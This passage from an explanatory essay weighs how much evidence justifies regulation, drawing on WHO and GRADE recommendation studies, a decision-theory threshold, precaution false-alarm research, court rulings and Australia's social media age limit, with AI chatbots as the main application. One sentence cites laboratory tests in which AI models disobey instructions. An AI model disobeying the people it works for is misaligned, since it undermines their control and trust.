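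Andrews and colleagues also give a cautionary example from the 1990s, when panels appeared to strongly recommend hormone therapy to women after menopause. Observational studies suggested that the therapy protected the heart, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer. Trials later refuted the heart benefit, at least for women well past menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. A weak recommendation would have left more room for women who preferred not to take that risk.

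Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence far more often than the exceptions allow. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined 456 graded recommendations that the organisation issued from 2007 to 2012. Of the 289 strong ones, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues examined 160 such recommendations. Only 25 fitted one of the five exceptions that allow a strong recommendation on weak evidence. Another 33 had better evidence than the panels had recognised, and 29 were statements of good practice. The remaining 73 should have been conditional.

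In interviews for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015), panel members explained why they had made strong recommendations on weak evidence. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were useful or feared that people would ignore them, and some mentioned politics. Others were certain of a benefit even though they had rated the evidence for it as low. *Going into the black box*, a study of one guideline on HIV testing, reports that countries may not adopt a conditional recommendation and donors may not pay for it. Some people interviewed for that study also thought GRADE was too focused on trials to judge public health programmes, so not every strong recommendation on weak evidence is a mistake. But a panel that has good reasons should state them. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023)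 found that most such recommendations in Irish national guidelines fit an exception, but no guideline specified which one.

Relying on expert consensus seems to make panels more likely to give strong recommendations on weak evidence. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined recommendations in American heart guidelines that had low-quality evidence. Of those based on expert consensus, 58% were strong, compared with 38% of the others. The two kinds may have covered different topics, but the result is a reason for AI panels to publish how they got from the evidence to their advice.

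### A threshold for acting

A simple formula from decision theory gives a way to check whether weak evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of that loss a rule would prevent, and *C* the rule's cost. Without the rule, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, society pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The rule is therefore worth having when

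*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose a rule imposes a burden of 1 unit, the harm it addresses would be 50 units, and the rule would prevent 40% of that harm. The rule is worth adopting if the probability that the harm is real exceeds 1 / (0.4 × 50), or 5%. A legislator who thinks the harm is probably not real, but puts its probability at 10%, should still vote for the rule.

The same numbers show what better evidence would be worth. The table gives total costs at a probability of 10%.

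| Choice | If the harm is real | If it isn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Rule now | 31 | 1 | 4 |
| Learn the truth first, in time to act | 31 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Rule now, repealed after a fifth of its cost if the harm isn't real | 31 | 0.2 | 3.28 |

Perfect information would reduce the expected cost from 4 to 3.1, so it is worth at most 0.9. Its whole value comes from avoiding an unnecessary rule in the nine cases out of ten where the harm isn't real. Actual studies are worth less because they leave some doubt and cost money.

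The information also has to come in time. If the harm is real and strikes before the study ends, society loses 50 instead of 31. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the chance that a real harm strikes before the study ends is below about 47%. The option in the last row of the table is often the best compromise, since it gains 0.72 of the possible 0.9 and leaves no one unprotected during the study.

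### What the formula leaves out

The hardest number to agree on is *p*. A GRADE rating can't supply it, because weak evidence of a harm doesn't make the harm unlikely. But legislators only need to agree on whether *p* is above the 5% threshold. If one estimates 8% and another 30%, they can vote the same way. If one estimates 1%, they at least know that they disagree about *p*.

People argue less about *r*, but it may be just as uncertain. If the rule in the example prevented only 10% of the loss, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. Evidence that a harm is serious is therefore weak support for a bill if nobody knows whether the bill would reduce that harm.

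The formula handles irreversible losses poorly because it treats them like any other loss. If *L* is human extinction, someone can give it a value so large that almost any probability justifies almost any rule. With a loss of a million units, the threshold in the example falls to 0.00025%, and no one can tell whether a probability is above or below that. A rule can also do permanent damage, for example by stopping research that would have led to a treatment.

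Finally, the formula adds up harms regardless of who bears them. An age limit might protect some children while cutting off an isolated teenager whose only friends are online. Adults would have to prove their age but get none of the protection. The total could favour the rule even if most people thought this distribution was unfair, so legislators need to consider the distribution separately.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

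People who favour early action often cite the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which collects cases where governments ignored warnings that proved right. In its second volume, from 2013, Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* looks for cases where governments acted on warnings that proved wrong. It examines 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation and accepts only four as false alarms. These were the American decision in 1977 to put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, a mass vaccination against swine flu, extra planting of corn in case a crop disease returned, and the slow approval of food irradiation.

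Hansen and Tickner classify about a third of the 88 cases as real risks and say "the jury is still out" on another third. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator acted on, or rules that addressed one risk but created or overlooked another. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

The cases don't support that conclusion. Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the critics' 88 accusations, and most of the 88 came from a handful of publications. Finding out how often precaution misfires would require following up a representative sample of precautionary rules. Wiener, a law professor who compares European and American regulation, insists on representative samples for much the same reason.

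Hansen and Tickner's definition also keeps the number of false alarms down. They count a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted and there is now "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk didn't exist. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up more than a third of the list. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the study labelled some risks "real" when no one had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

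The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precaution, made a similar complaint in an article on Cambridge Network, but wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner's chapter leaves open whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is risky. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, and they class the scare over it as an alarm on which no regulator acted.

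Acting on a false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision. In 1976 a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at an American army base and killed one. President Ford approved $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented 40% of a similar loss, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 9%. Experts then knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. The decision looks reasonable on those figures, but they leave out the deaths that Hansen and Tickner attribute to the programme.

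A government that follows the formula should expect many false alarms. If it passes a rule whenever the probability of harm is 10%, nine out of ten of its rules will turn out to be unnecessary. If regulators have had very few false alarms, they may have been waiting for too much evidence.

### What courts demand

European Union law allows regulators to act before a risk is proven, but it requires a minimum of evidence. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic that Pfizer sold to make livestock grow faster. Regulators feared that its use would produce resistant bacteria that could infect people. According to *Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law*, the court allowed measures without conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but not measures based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Regulators must first assess how probable and how serious the harm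 is.

A claim graded very low can meet this standard. Laboratory tests in which AI models disobey instructions are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, but they are more than conjecture. A scenario that nobody has tested or modelled would probably not meet it.

In practice the boundary is unclear. Ferri analyses the Court of Justice's rulings and finds that some structural aspects of the precautionary principle remain unsettled. Lofstedt argues in *The precautionary principle in the EU* (2014) that regulators and courts misinterpret the principle and don't follow the European Commission's guidance. Under that guidance, issued in 2000, measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review.

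American courts demand much stronger evidence when a law restricts speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression. The Court said these studies did not prove that the games caused aggression, and that any effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of other media. It held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because California "bears the risk of uncertainty". Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that courts should defer to the legislature when experts disagree.

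The standard depends on the kind of law. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. The Court applied a less demanding test because it reasoned that minors have no right to see this material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Texas did not have to prove that pornography harms children the way California would have had to for games.

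Social media laws fall between the two. In spring 2025, federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' accounts. In August, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the case continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November, an appeals court let Florida enforce restrictions on accounts for younger teenagers during its appeal. Neither the Mississippi order nor the Florida order settled whether the state's law was constitutional.

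How much evidence a state needs to restrict chatbots depends largely on whether their output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, declined to rule at that early stage that it does. If higher courts treat it as speech, a state that limits what chatbots may say to teenagers could need the kind of causal evidence that California lacked in 2011. The current evidence, graded very low, would not be nearly enough.

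### Australia's age limit

Australia acted on evidence that would probably have failed in *Brown*. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies and no penalties for children or parents. More than 140 academics and organisations had objected in a joint letter that an age limit was too blunt, and a Senate committee gave the public about one day to comment on the bill.

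The evidence supports only a small average harm, with low certainty, so the size of that harm is not enough to justify the law. The best argument for the law is Haidt's point about peer groups, which a national limit can test directly.

The first official results measured compliance. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies acted, but not how many children stayed off social media, because a child can have several accounts and open new ones. The figure also doesn't measure changes in sleep, depression or bullying. The eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the law, is running a longer evaluation with academic advisers, and the law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect.

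That evaluation would have been easier if parliament had introduced the limit in different states at different times, because researchers could then have compared the states. They can still compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over, but many of them are friends with each other, so the comparison could miss the effect on peer groups. The law also has no expiry date, so if the results are unclear, the limit will stay in force unless parliament votes to change it.

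### Matching the rule to the grade

The weaker the evidence, the cheaper and easier to undo a rule should be. The table gives a starting point.

| Evidence of harm | Rules it can usually support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture only | None that bind companies, but research funding | A study of whether the harm could happen |
| Very low certainty | Duties to report, test and give researchers access | Reports of how often chatbots fail users in crisis |
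| Low certainty | Limits that are easy to reverse, with an expiry date | A default cap on session length for teenagers |
| Moderate or high certainty | Lasting restrictions and bans | A ban on apps that make nude images of real people |

Reporting duties suit very weak evidence because their main benefit is information. In the worked example, perfect information was worth 0.9, so a reporting duty with a one-in-three chance of settling the question in time would be worth 0.3. It would be well worth imposing if its burden were 0.1. Courts can still block such duties. In 2024 an American appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content, because the requirement probably violated their freedom of speech.

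Hansen and Tickner also describe how American regulators limited nitrites in bacon instead of banning them. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted level and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. The department then began monitoring the results, and within a year nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens, while people were still protected against botulism.

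A limit is reversible only if someone can realistically undo it. An expiry date helps, as does stating in advance who will measure the effect and what result would end the limit. But some effects outlast a repeal. If an age limit leads companies to collect millions of identity documents, repealing it won't recover any that thieves have already stolen.

The evidence grade alone shouldn't decide whether to adopt a rule. Some rules don't depend on a trend or an average effect. For example, a ban on AI-generated child abuse material is justified whether or not the amount is growing. An expensive reporting system may be a bad idea even when the evidence is strong.

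Possible catastrophes are the main exception to the table. When a developer can't rule out that a new model would help someone make a pandemic virus, a government could reasonably order a short delay for more tests, even if the evidence has very low certainty. The delay has drawbacks, especially if the model would have helped medical researchers, but the government can end it as soon as the tests are done. The case for a delay is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already saved.
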